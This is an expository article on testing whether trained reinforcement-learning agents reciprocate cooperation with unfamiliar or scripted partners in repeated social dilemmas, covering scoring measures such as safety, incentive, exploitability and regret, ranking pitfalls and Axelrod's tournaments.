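# Testing whether trained agents reciprocate with scripted and unfamiliar partners

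## Reciprocity, repeated games and the need for unfamiliar partners

Reciprocity means basing one's cooperation on how cooperatively the partner has behaved. Game theorists and biologists have studied it for decades, mostly in games where the same two players meet many times. Computer scientists now train agents in such games by reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error, and some of these agents end up cooperating with one another. This does not show whether they would also cooperate with a cooperative stranger and stop cooperating with an uncooperative one. Testing that requires partners the agents never met in training.

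### The game and its payoffs

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The usual payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each cell of the payoff table gives the row player's points first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both defect, each gets only 1 point, while each would get 3 if both cooperated. Taking turns exploiting each other averages 2.5 points per round for each player, so a pair does best by cooperating every round.

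In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same players repeat this game and remember earlier rounds, so their choices depend heavily on how the game ends. Suppose both know that they will play exactly 100 rounds. Nothing follows round 100, so both defect in it. Their choices in round 99 therefore can't affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that people in long games of fixed length mostly ignore this logic until the last few rounds. A learning agent that can tell how many rounds remain may well discover it.

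The common remedy is to leave the end uncertain. After every round the game continues with probability p, the "shadow of the future", so no player knows whether a round is the last. Suppose a partner cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good. Cooperating throughout against this partner earns an expected 3/(1 − p) points. Defecting throughout earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperation does at least as well once p reaches 1/2, which means a game of two rounds on average. A partner who copies the other player's last move is easier to exploit, because a player can alternate between defecting for 5 points and cooperating for 0. Alternating earns an expected 5/(1 − p²), and steady cooperation does at least as well only when p is 2/3 or higher. Above these thresholds, a purely selfish player does best by cooperating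 with these conditional cooperators, but against a partner who always cooperates, defecting earns more at every value of p.

### The classic strategies

Always-cooperate and always-defect make the same move every round. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. It became famous for winning the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the early 1980s. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for the rest of the game, while a k-strikes version does so only after k defections. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move after a good payoff (5 or 3) and changes it after a bad one (1 or 0).

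All of these except k-strikes with k above one are memory-one strategies, meaning that the next move depends only on what both players did in the previous round. K-strikes with k above one also has to count. Apart from the opening move, a memory-one strategy is completely described by four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. *Generosity Pays in the Presence of Direct Reciprocity* sets out this description. In the table below, CD means that the strategy cooperated and its partner defected. The third column shows six rounds against a partner who plays the fixed script C C D C D C.

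| Strategy | Chance of cooperating after CC, CD, DC, DD | Moves against the script | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 1, 1, 1, 1 | C C C C C C | 12 |
| Always-defect | 0, 0, 0, 0 | D D D D D D | 22 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1, 0, 1, 0 | C C C D C D | 16 |
| Grim trigger | 1, 0, 0, 0 | C C C D D D | 17 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1, 0, 0, 1 | C C C D D C | 15 |

Four of the five strategies, all except always-defect, make the same moves in the first three rounds. The partner's defection in round 3 separates always-cooperate from the other three, its return to cooperation in round 4 separates tit-for-tat from the remaining two, and only its second defection separates grim trigger from win-stay lose-shift. Always-defect scores highest because a scripted partner cannot retaliate.

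All four strategies are "nice", the term *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) uses for strategies that are never the first to defect. Nice strategies can differ greatly in how they cope with mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the two then take turns defecting. If mistakes occur at any constant rate below one half, their long-run average falls to 2.25 points a round, the same as if both players chose by coin toss. After a single mistake, two win-stay lose-shift players both defect for one round and then return to cooperating, while two grim players never recover.

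### How an agent learns to play

An agent can learn such a rule through reinforcement learning, without anyone writing it by hand. The agent starts with more or less random behaviour, receives numerical rewards for its actions, and adjusts its parameters, which in current work are usually the weights of a neural network, to collect more reward over the long run. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action given what the agent observes.

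An agent is frozen when the experimenter stops changing those numbers. It no longer learns from one game to the next, but it can still respond to events within a game, though only if its policy has access to the past. Tit-for-tat, for example, is a fixed rule that responds to every defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, explain that an agent that sees only the present state of the board cannot reward earlier cooperation.

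In self-play, agents train against copies of themselves or a fixed group of fellow learners. Their self-play score is their return, or total reward, against those partners. Self-play has often failed to find cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained memory-one policies on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 5 per cent chance of stopping after each round, and started every game as if both players had just cooperated. The agents could have learned tit-for-tat, grim trigger or win-stay lose-shift, but they cooperated reliably only when the experimenters changed the payoffs so much that cooperating was the better move in any case, and the game was no longer a dilemma.

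An agent's training partners can affect whether it learns to cooperate. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents that trained against a mixture of other learners and simple fixed strategies came to cooperate in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, while agents that trained only against one other learner ended up in mutual defection. The proposed explanation is that varied partners give an agent a reason to work out, during the game, whom it is facing.

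### Coins and Clean Up

Outside textbook games, agents seldom have a single action that counts as cooperating. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, argued that cooperativeness is a property of whole policies and is often a matter of degree. In their sequential social dilemmas, the agents' interests still conflict, but each choice plays out over many steps of movement and action. To check that a game qualifies, a researcher chooses policies that count as cooperating and defecting, pairs them in every combination, and tests whether the long-run returns are ordered as in a social dilemma.

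Coins, which Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced, is the simplest of these games in common use. Two players, each assigned a colour, move around a five-by-five grid where coins of both colours appear. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Taking the other player's coin therefore lowers the pair's total by 1 point, so the pair does best when each player takes only coins of its own colour.

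In the game Coins, Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a cooperative policy on the sum of both players' rewards and a selfish one on the player's own reward. Two cooperative agents averaged 68 points each, and two selfish agents averaged 2 each. When a selfish agent played a cooperative one, the selfish agent averaged 109 and the cooperative one −56. These scores rank the four outcomes in the same order as the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Later researchers rebuilt Coins with different rules for when coins appear, so scores from different versions are not comparable.

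*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduced Clean Up, under the name Cleanup, as a game for a larger group of five players, who earn 1 point for each apple they collect. Apples grow in a field fed by a separate body of water. Waste builds up in the water and slows apple growth in proportion, until at high levels no apples grow. Each game begins just past that point, so somebody has to leave the field and clean the water before anyone can collect apples. Cleaning earns no points, so a player does better by staying in the field while others clean, but if everybody stays there, nobody earns anything. Players can also fine one another with a punishment beam.

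Reciprocity is harder to identify here than in Coins. Each player sees only part of the map, and free-riding harms the group only after a delay. The group also does best when some players clean while others eat, so a player among the apples may be shirking or taking a fair turn.

### Why success among familiar partners proves little

Two trained agents that earn 3 points a round in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, or leave each other's coins alone, may have learned to reciprocate, but a pair that cooperates unconditionally would score the same. So would a pair that cooperates only with partners who show some private habit that both picked up in training, as long as the habit doesn't lower their score. The self-play score cannot separate these policies from reciprocity because neither agent ever defects or meets a stranger, so we never see how either would respond to a defection. Testing agents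 against tit-for-tat has a similar limitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that tit-for-tat cannot distinguish any two nice strategies, since it never defects first and so gives them nothing to react to.

Lerer and Peysakhovich measured the difference in a Coins tournament. They entered the cooperative and selfish policies along with a reciprocating agent, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), which punishes a partner who gains from defecting and later returns to cooperation. They averaged the returns over 1,000 games per pairing.

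| Agent | With its own kind | With a selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 68 | −56 |
| amTFT | 63 | −14 |

Always-cooperate scores slightly higher in self-play, but pairing the agents with a single unfamiliar partner reverses the ranking by a wide margin. Always-cooperate's vulnerability to exploitation also matters outside toy games. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that rational agents will exploit an unconditional cooperator, and counts an agent as robust only if it stops cooperating on evidence that the other side is uncooperative.

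The private habits are harder to spot, and most of the evidence for them comes from games in which the players share all rewards. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the simplest example. Robots that must avoid a collision learn in self-play to swerve left or to swerve right, and either habit works perfectly between robots trained together. Robots from separate training runs crash half the time when paired. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, studied the same failure in the card game Hanabi. In the cooking game of *OvercookedV2* (2025), self-play agents signal to each other by placing an ingredient on the middle counter. The signal means nothing to an unknown partner, and the agents stall or keep delivering the wrong dish. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) still treats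 arbitrary self-play conventions as the obstacle to overcome.

In a social dilemma, such a habit can also lead an agent to mistake a harmless stranger for a defector. Lerer and Peysakhovich's version of grim trigger for Coins made this mistake because it compared each of the partner's actions with the one its own cooperative policy would have chosen and treated any difference as a defection. It averaged 2 points even when paired with another agent of the same design, no better than two selfish agents. amTFT bases its response on whether the partner gained from the action, so it tolerates a different route to the same coin.

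Cooperation can also mislead when an agent's partners reciprocate, because the agent may not have acquired a lasting habit of cooperating. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019), Eccles, Hughes and colleagues trained one selfish learner in Clean Up beside four agents that matched its behaviour, and the learner began to clean because its neighbours made cleaning worthwhile. When several copies of that learner went on training together without the reciprocating agents, cleaning and returns quickly fell. Since the copies were still learning, the experiment cannot show how a frozen copy would have treated a stranger.

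Researchers are therefore interested in held-out partners, which the tested agent never met in training. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) presents a benchmark built around such partners and warns that without them, researchers may mistake agents becoming "increasingly overfit to one another's behavior" for progress. The underlying reason, according to *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), is that a partner's behaviour is part of an agent's environment, and a policy that works in one environment can be useless in another.

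### Reciprocity written by hand and reciprocity learned from reward

How much a tester knows in advance depends on where the agent's reciprocity came from. In amTFT, training produces a cooperative policy and a selfish one, and a hand-written rule determines when the agent switches between them. The agent adds up what its partner has gained by departing from cooperation. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent defects for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained. A tester can read this rule, predict what the agent should do, and look for errors in the agent's estimates.

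Eccles and colleagues had their agents learn the response itself. Their "imitators" receive the ordinary reward of the game plus a penalty that grows with the gap between their own niceness and the partner's. In one version the experimenters define niceness by hand, for instance as the negative of the number of coins recently stolen. In the other, a neural network learns to estimate how much the partner's actions help or hurt the imitator's future return. Both versions did better than selfish agents in Coins, but neither came near amTFT's almost perfect cooperation. Eccles and colleagues attribute this to amTFT's hard switch between two policies, which gives the partner a clearer signal than a graded response does. The learned method has the advantage in games like Clean Up, where it may be impossible to run a perfect simulation forward and cooperation can take more than one form.

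Other agents, such as those that learned to cooperate by training with a mixed pool of partners, get no explicit bonus for matching a partner's behaviour, so any reciprocity has to arise because it increases their reward. Some learned cooperators can also induce cooperation in others. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), a frozen agent did this with independent learners that would otherwise have settled on non-cooperative behaviour. This is better evidence of a conditional response than a high self-play score, because learners in Lerer and Peysakhovich's version of the same exercise exploited a teacher that always cooperated. It is still indirect, because it shows how the learners ended up behaving but not which of their moves the frozen agent was responding to.

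A learned reciprocator has no written rule for the tester to consult. An imitator learns how to respond to defection from the defections its training partners happened to commit, but an unfamiliar partner may defect at other times, in other ways or after a long period of cooperation. The tester has to specify the right response in those cases separately.

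## Deciding what counts as correct reciprocity and how to score it

Before testing an agent, the tester has to decide which responses count as correct. Researchers have used at least four standards: whether the agent behaves as Axelrod recommended, earns as much as possible from each partner, protects itself from exploitation, or gives its partners a reason to cooperate. Tit-for-tat does fairly well by all four against many partners, so they are easy to mistake for a single standard. They conflict when the partner always cooperates, and a tester who simply averages scores can rank a constant defector first.

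### Four standards

In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod traces success in his tournaments to four properties. A successful strategy is nice, meaning it cooperates as long as the other player does; provocable, meaning it responds to an uncalled-for defection; forgiving once it has responded; and clear enough for the other player to recognise its pattern of behaviour and adapt. Axelrod had expected strategies that were slow to respond to defection to do better, and was surprised that quick responses did. The longer defections go unanswered, the more likely the other player is to conclude that defecting is worthwhile.

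There is a trade-off between provocability and forgiveness. In the imitators that Eccles and colleagues built, a single number sets how quickly a partner's past conduct stops affecting the agent, so prolonging the agent's response to bad conduct also delays forgiveness. They also made clarity testable by requiring the agent to respond within the same game, because otherwise its partner has no chance to adapt.

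The second standard is based only on the agent's earnings. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (2019) points out that no single behaviour is best against every opponent, so a sensible standard has to set different requirements for different partners. Powers and Shoham proposed such a standard in 2004, which *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) summarises. Against a chosen class of opponents, the agent should earn nearly as much as the best possible reply would. Against any opponent, it should earn nearly its security value, the amount it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does, which in the prisoner's dilemma is 1 point a round. Against a copy of itself, it should earn about as much as it would in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.

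A strategy meets the third standard if no partner can exploit it. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, call a strategy defensible if no co-player can earn more than it does in the long run. According to *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020), tit-for-tat and grim trigger are both defensible because a defector can gain an advantage over them only once. But always-defect is also defensible, so meeting this standard does not show that an agent cooperates with anybody.

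Under the fourth standard, an agent reciprocates correctly if a self-interested partner would do best by cooperating with it. An agent can meet this standard and still defect first. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) trained agents in a six-round prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that always found its most profitable reply. Agents trained only against this opponent learned to defect in the first round and copy the opponent afterwards, since a rational opponent would cooperate despite the opening defection. Two such agents would defect against each other for the whole game. Agents that also trained against themselves learned tit-for-tat.

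### Measures built from the two players' returns

Let U(X, Y) be the average total that X earns in a game against Y. The agent's return is then U(agent, partner) and the partner's return is U(partner, agent). Writing C for always-cooperate and D for always-defect, Lerer and Peysakhovich combine these returns into three measures of a strategy X:

- Self-match = U(X, X)
- Safety = U(X, D) − U(D, D)
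- Incentive = U(C, X) − U(D, X)

Safety compares what X earns against a defector with what another defector would have earned in X's place. Incentive is what a partner gains by always cooperating with X instead of always defecting. The next table lists both values for a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds with the usual payoffs and no mistakes.

| Strategy | Self-match | Safety | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
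| Always-cooperate | 300 | −100 | −200 |
| Always-defect | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| Tit-for-tat | 300 | −1 | 196 |
| Grim trigger | 300 | −1 | 196 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 300 | −50 | 0 |

Four strategies tie on self-match, but safety and incentive distinguish most of them. Win-stay lose-shift does surprisingly badly because it alternates between cooperating and defecting against a constant defector. The defector earns 5 points and 1 point in turn, for a total of 300, the same as a cooperator would have earned. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger score the same on all three measures, even though only tit-for-tat forgives defection.

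The measures also work in games without a single cooperative action, if the tester has a cooperative policy and a selfish policy to replace C and D. In Coins, Lerer and Peysakhovich's reciprocating agent amTFT had an incentive score of 33, compared with −41 for the cooperative policy and −58 for the selfish one. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2022) extended the measures to groups of four. Its unconditionally nice agent and its best reciprocator produced almost the same total welfare when each played with others of its type, 67.8 and 67.1 on a common scale. But the nice agent scored −17.8 on incentive and −15.2 on safety, while the reciprocator scored 16.8 and −1.2.

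A positive incentive score does not rule out cheating, because it compares only two ways of treating the agent. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, shows the gap. A constant defector earns 108 points from it in 100 rounds and a constant cooperator earns 300, so its incentive score is a healthy 192. But a partner who defects every other round never provokes it and earns 400. To catch this, the tester needs the best return that any partner Z could get from the agent:

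Exploitability = max over Z of U(Z, X) − U(C, X)

This comes to 2 points for tit-for-tat, since a partner can defect in the last round without retaliation, and 200 points for always-cooperate. In larger games, the tester has to search for Z or train it as an exploiter.

Aghajohari and colleagues argue that an agent's result against such a best-responding opponent is a reasonable basis for comparing agents, and their results in Coins show that a tester who looks only at retaliation can prefer the more exploitable agent. They compared their own agent with agents trained by POLA, an earlier method in which an agent anticipates its partner's next few steps of learning. The POLA agents did better against a constant defector, averaging −0.03 compared with −0.11 for the newer agent. But an opponent that searched ahead for its best reply cooperated fully with the newer agent, whereas it earned more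 from the POLA agents by sometimes defecting.

### Regret, and why the whole game has to be replayed

Regret measures how much the agent failed to earn from a given partner Y:

Regret(X, Y) = max over Z of U(Z, Y) − U(X, Y)

Regret is easy to confuse with exploitability. Regret measures how much more a different agent could have scored with the same partner, while exploitability measures how much more a different partner could have scored with the same agent.

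Regret should be calculated using how the partner would have reacted to different moves. Suppose two tit-for-tat players cooperate for 100 rounds and earn 300 points each. If the partner's 100 logged cooperations are held fixed, defecting every round would have earned 500, so the agent appears to have lost 200 points. This is called external regret, and it ignores that the partner would have retaliated from the second round on. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) works through this case and shows that external regret grows with the length of the game, while regret that accounts for the partner's reaction stays constant. With the payoffs used here, the latter is 2 points, which the agent could again have gained by defecting in the last round.

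A tester also can't assume that the two calculations will usually agree. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and Marinov (2018) proved that in some settings any sequence of play that does well on one must do badly on the other. They also found a large class of learning algorithms that can do well on both if the opponent uses one too, but tit-for-tat and grim trigger are not in that class. So against scripted reciprocators, the tester should play the alternative policy from the first round and never substitute different moves into an old log.

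In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a program can find the exact best reply to a simple script. Elsewhere this usually takes too much computation, and *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) instead estimates regret using a fixed set of candidate policies. Regret is the amount by which the best candidate outscores the agent, or zero if none does. This estimate is a lower bound, since a policy outside the set might beat the agent even when no candidate does.

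### The response to a defection and the return to cooperation

Returns show the consequences of a policy but often leave its rule unclear. A more direct measure is how much the agent's cooperation changes after the partner defects. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) describes strategies by two probabilities: p, the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and q, the chance of cooperating after the partner defected. Their difference gives the size of the response:

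Response = p − q

Tit-for-tat scores 1. Always-cooperate and always-defect both score 0, so the tester needs to report p and q as well as their difference. The two probabilities can also hide a dependence on the agent's own last move. After its partner defects, win-stay lose-shift always defects if it had cooperated and always cooperates if it had defected. Averaging over equal numbers of both cases makes it look as if the strategy ignored its partner. The tester can avoid this by calculating the response separately after the agent's own cooperations and after its own defections.

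*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) used a simpler version, comparing how often trained agents defected against a partner that always defected and one that always cooperated. This comparison can separate reciprocators from naive cooperators, but it can't show how an agent reacts to one defection in a game that has otherwise gone well. To test that, the tester can play pairs of games that share the same history up to some round, then have the partner defect in one game and cooperate in the other. Logs of free play are less reliable because a partner's defection is often a response to something the agent did.

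Several published measures use Axelrod's words with different meanings. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), which tested language models, counts a player as nice in a game if it was not the first to defect. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) defines niceness by the first move alone, so a player who cooperates once and then always defects counts as nice. It defines forgivingness as the share of the opponent's defections that the player answers by cooperating on the next move. Tit-for-tat scores zero on this measure, although it was Axelrod's model of a forgiving strategy, because Axelrod meant returning to cooperation after retaliating. The same paper uses a "good-partner rating", the share of games in which a player cooperated at least as often as its partner. This rating doesn't distinguish always-cooperate from tit-for-tat. Both score perfectly, since tit-for-tat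 cooperates once at the start and then once for every cooperation it has seen.

Forgiveness in Axelrod's sense is better measured by recovery time, the number of rounds between an isolated defection and the return of lasting mutual cooperation. Suppose a scripted partner defects once and otherwise always cooperates. Tit-for-tat defects in the next round and cooperates in the one after, so its recovery time is two. Grim trigger never recovers. Neither does win-stay lose-shift, which switches to defection, earns 5 points a round against the cooperating script, and so keeps defecting. When win-stay lose-shift plays a copy of itself, however, it recovers from a single defection in two rounds, while tit-for-tat playing its own copy never does. Testers should therefore report the partner along with the recovery time.

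The test also has to run long enough for cooperation to recover after a defection. In the model of *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026), players respond to their partner's conduct over the last k periods, and cooperation takes between k and 2k periods to recover. After a defection in period 10, players with a memory of five periods were back to normal by period 20, but players with a memory of ten took until period 29. If the game had stopped at period 20, the second group would have looked as if they never forgave.

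### Whether to reward exploiting an unconditional cooperator

An agent that plays 100 rounds against an always-cooperate partner can earn 300 points by cooperating or 500 by defecting. Under the return standard, always-defect therefore has no regret, while tit-for-tat has a regret of 200. Axelrod's criteria reverse this ranking, since tit-for-tat meets them fully and always-defect does about as badly as possible.

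One argument for rewarding exploitation is that most reinforcement learning agents train to maximise their own return, and an unconditional cooperator gives them no reason to cooperate. Agapiou and colleagues describe unconditional defection as the optimal strategy against a mostly cooperative partner in one Melting Pot scenario. Biologists have another reason. In a population of nice reciprocators, unconditional cooperators earn as much as everybody else, so their numbers can grow by chance until defectors have plenty of cooperators to exploit. Murase and Baek therefore require a successful strategy to earn strictly more than an unconditional cooperator when the two meet, a property they call distinguishability. A nice strategy can satisfy it if players sometimes make mistakes. For example, win-stay lose-shift cooperates with an unconditional cooperator until it defects by accident, then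 keeps defecting because that earns more.

The argument against defecting on an unconditional cooperator is that it isn't reciprocity, since a partner who has cooperated in every round has done nothing to provoke it. Defecting also leaves that partner with 0 points instead of 300. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) takes this side and calls the rate of defection against an always-cooperate partner the "troublemaking rate". A practical objection is that an agent cannot tell an unconditional cooperator from grim trigger without defecting, and if the partner is grim trigger, defecting in the first round limits the agent to at most 104 of the 302 points available. No agent can reach zero regret against both unless it knows in advance which one it is playing.

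For a test of reciprocity, the second side has the better case. The drift argument concerns populations that evolve over many generations, whereas a frozen agent in a test does not evolve. More importantly, a high return against an unconditional cooperator doesn't show that an agent responds conditionally, because an agent that defects against everybody gets the highest return against that partner. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), agents trained as best responses to other agents learned to defect however cooperative their partners were. A tester interested in general competence may still want to reward exploitation, but should then describe the result as competence.

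Scoring agents by average return can reward exploitation as well as cooperation. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, built an agent called DUOS that keeps adjusting its policy from one 20-round match to the next. It came first on average return in an iterated prisoner's dilemma tournament. With a copy of itself, it cooperated almost completely by the end. With a simple learner, it ended up cooperating in 16.4 per cent of rounds while the learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent. Average return alone doesn't distinguish the two behaviours. It also differs from outscoring the partner. DUOS lost six of its eight head-to-head contests and still came first, because a player who wins a match by 2.10 points a round to 1.30 scores less than one who draws at 3.

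### How one partner can reverse the ranking

The disagreement about unconditional cooperators affects the final ranking when a tester averages scores over partners. For example, three agents might each play 100 rounds against each of four partners: always-cooperate, always-defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat. Each cell gives the agent's points first and the partner's second.

| Agent | Always-cooperate | Always-defect | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Agent's average |
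|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 300, 300 | 99, 104 | 300, 300 | 300, 300 | 249.75 |
| Always-cooperate | 300, 300 | 0, 500 | 300, 300 | 300, 300 | 225 |
| Always-defect | 500, 0 | 100, 100 | 104, 99 | 104, 99 | 202 |

Tit-for-tat comes first and always-defect last, as most people would expect. If a second always-cooperate partner replaces the tit-for-tat partner, tit-for-tat still averages 249.75 and always-cooperate still averages 225, because both earn 300 from either partner. Always-defect earns 500 from the new partner, compared with 104 from the old one. This raises its average from 202 to 301 and moves it from last place to first, although no agent has changed its behaviour.

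The table shows where the change comes from. Compared with tit-for-tat, always-defect gains 200 points from each unconditional cooperator and 1 from each defector, and loses 196 to each reciprocator. With c unconditional cooperators, d defectors and r reciprocators in the suite, it therefore ranks above tit-for-tat whenever

200c + d > 196r

Which strategy wins depends on the suite's mix of unconditional cooperators and reciprocators. Even the original result depended on having two reciprocators. If the tester drops the tit-for-tat partner and keeps the other three, always-defect wins by 234.67 to 233.

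Each of the three agents scored the same against grim trigger as against tit-for-tat, so the original suite in effect counted one partner twice. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) warns that redundant tests and weak opponents bias averages in this way. It proposes Nash averaging, which sets the weights from the results so that duplicates have no effect. The method applies to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that earlier extensions to games like the prisoner's dilemma did not guarantee the same protection, and offers a rating that does. These methods correct for accidental repetition, but they can't settle whether 500 points taken from an unconditional cooperator should count in the agent's favour.

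Adjusting for each partner's difficulty does not settle the ranking either. *ZSC-Eval* (2023), a toolkit for testing cooperation with unfamiliar teammates, compares an agent's score with that of an approximate best response to each partner. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023) suggests a separate benchmark for each partner so that difficult ones do not dominate the total. Both deal with games in which the players share a goal, so the best response to a partner is also good for that partner. In the example above, dividing each return by the best possible return against that partner gives tit-for-tat 0.89 and always-defect 0.67 with the original suite. When the second always-cooperate partner replaces the tit-for-tat partner, the scores are 0.80 and 0.84, and the ranking reverses as before.

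Real tournaments have the same weakness. Lee and colleagues also entered DUOS in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. One rival, SHAPER, always drove straight, and DUOS did not swerve either, so they mostly crashed. DUOS came third when SHAPER was in the tournament and first when it was removed.

A tester should therefore publish the full table of agents against partners, with both players' returns in each cell. In the second suite, always-defect left its partners with an average of 49.75 points, while tit-for-tat left them with 251, a difference that appears in the partners' returns but not in the average of 301. The table should also include cooperation rates, responses to a scripted defection, recovery times and the spread over repeated games. Readers who disagree about unconditional cooperators can then apply their own standard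 to the same data.

If the tester also wants a single average, they should weight partners by how likely the agent is to meet them, and fix the weights before seeing any results. If nobody knows that mix, reporting how far the weights can move before the ranking changes is more informative. For example, with always-defect partners fixed at a quarter of the suite, tit-for-tat ranks above always-defect until unconditional cooperators make up about 37 per cent.

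## Testing against libraries of tournament strategies

Tournaments have produced the largest ready-made stock of partners for the iterated prisoner's dilemma. A free software library now holds more than 200 strategies, many of them written for tournaments or published in research papers. Researchers can easily run a frozen agent against all of them, but it is harder to work out how many were unfamiliar to the agent, because the best-known trained strategies were trained against much of the same collection later used to test them.

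### Axelrod's two tournaments

*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports a tournament of 14 programs, submitted mostly by experts in game theory. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Tit-for-tat won with an average of 504 points a match, while two programs that always cooperated would earn 600 each. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports that tit-for-tat also won a second tournament, whose 62 entrants knew the results of the first.

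This time the entrants did not know how long a match would last. The rules gave each round a 0.00346 chance of being the last, which makes the median match 200 rounds long. In practice Axelrod drew five lengths beforehand and used the same five for every pair. His article lists only four: 63, 77, 151 and 308. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) inferred from the reported average of 151 that the fifth was 156.

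In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) re-examined the full score table of the first tournament to see how much tit-for-tat's success depended on the other entries. The top eight programs were all nice and earned about 600 points from one another, so their order depended on what they earned from the rest. The programs by Downing and Graaskamp affected that order most, and Axelrod called such programs "kingmakers". Tit-for-tat earned 597 points from Graaskamp's program, while the runner-up, by Tideman and Chieruzzi, earned 310. Without Graaskamp's program, the runner-up comes first with an average of about 514 and tit-for-tat second with about 498.

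Rapoport and colleagues also changed the format by dividing the 15 programs into three groups of five, in every possible way, and having the group winners meet in a final. Tit-for-tat won 11 per cent of these tournaments, and Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30 per cent. When only the eight nice programs played one another, tit-for-tat tied for last place.

Tit-for-tat's second win was more robust. Knight and colleagues got the surviving code of the 1980 entries running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times, since many entries make random choices. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the repeats, and a more elaborate relative of it by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent. When the researchers added 209 newer strategies one at a time, tit-for-tat still won 85 per cent of the time. When they added all 209 at once, the best of the original entries was Borufsen's, in 16th place. The original field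 had been unusually favourable to tit-for-tat, with an average cooperation rate of 75 per cent and many entries designed to resemble tit-for-tat or work well with it.

Axelrod found in the second tournament that a program's scores against just five of the entries predicted its overall average very well. In the rerun, scores against the same five still accounted for about 96 per cent of the variation in average scores. A small suite of well-chosen partners can therefore stand in for the field of 63 when estimating a program's average score against that field, but a different field would need its own five.

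### The Axelrod library as a test instrument

The Axelrod Python library collects strategies from both of Axelrod's tournaments, the research literature and volunteers. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* reports that it contains 240 strategies. They range from always-defect to programs that learn during a match, and include fixed cycles such as C C D, "probers" that defect early to see how their partner responds, and "handshake" strategies that cooperate only with partners who open with the right sequence of moves. Automated tests check that each strategy behaves as intended. For entries in Axelrod's first tournament, the tests rely on the descriptions in the published report because the original code is lost.

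In each round of every match, the library gives both strategies the history so far, collects a C or a D from each, and records the payoffs. To enter a trained agent, the tester writes an adapter that turns the history into the agent's usual input and the agent's output into a move. Knight and colleagues did the same for the 1980 programs, which are in Fortran. They also found that the program that had come second in 1980 counted its partner's cooperations but didn't reliably set the count back to zero, so one match could influence the next. The same fault could just as easily affect a neural network, so an agent with an internal memory needs a reset before every match.

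*Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) shows that setting up a whole tournament takes only a few lines of code. The tester supplies the list of players, the number of rounds or the chance that a match ends after each round, the noise level and the number of repetitions. The output gives each player's score, cooperation rate and number of matches won, as well as how often it cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Ranking the players requires every pair to play, but testing one agent requires only the matches that involve it.

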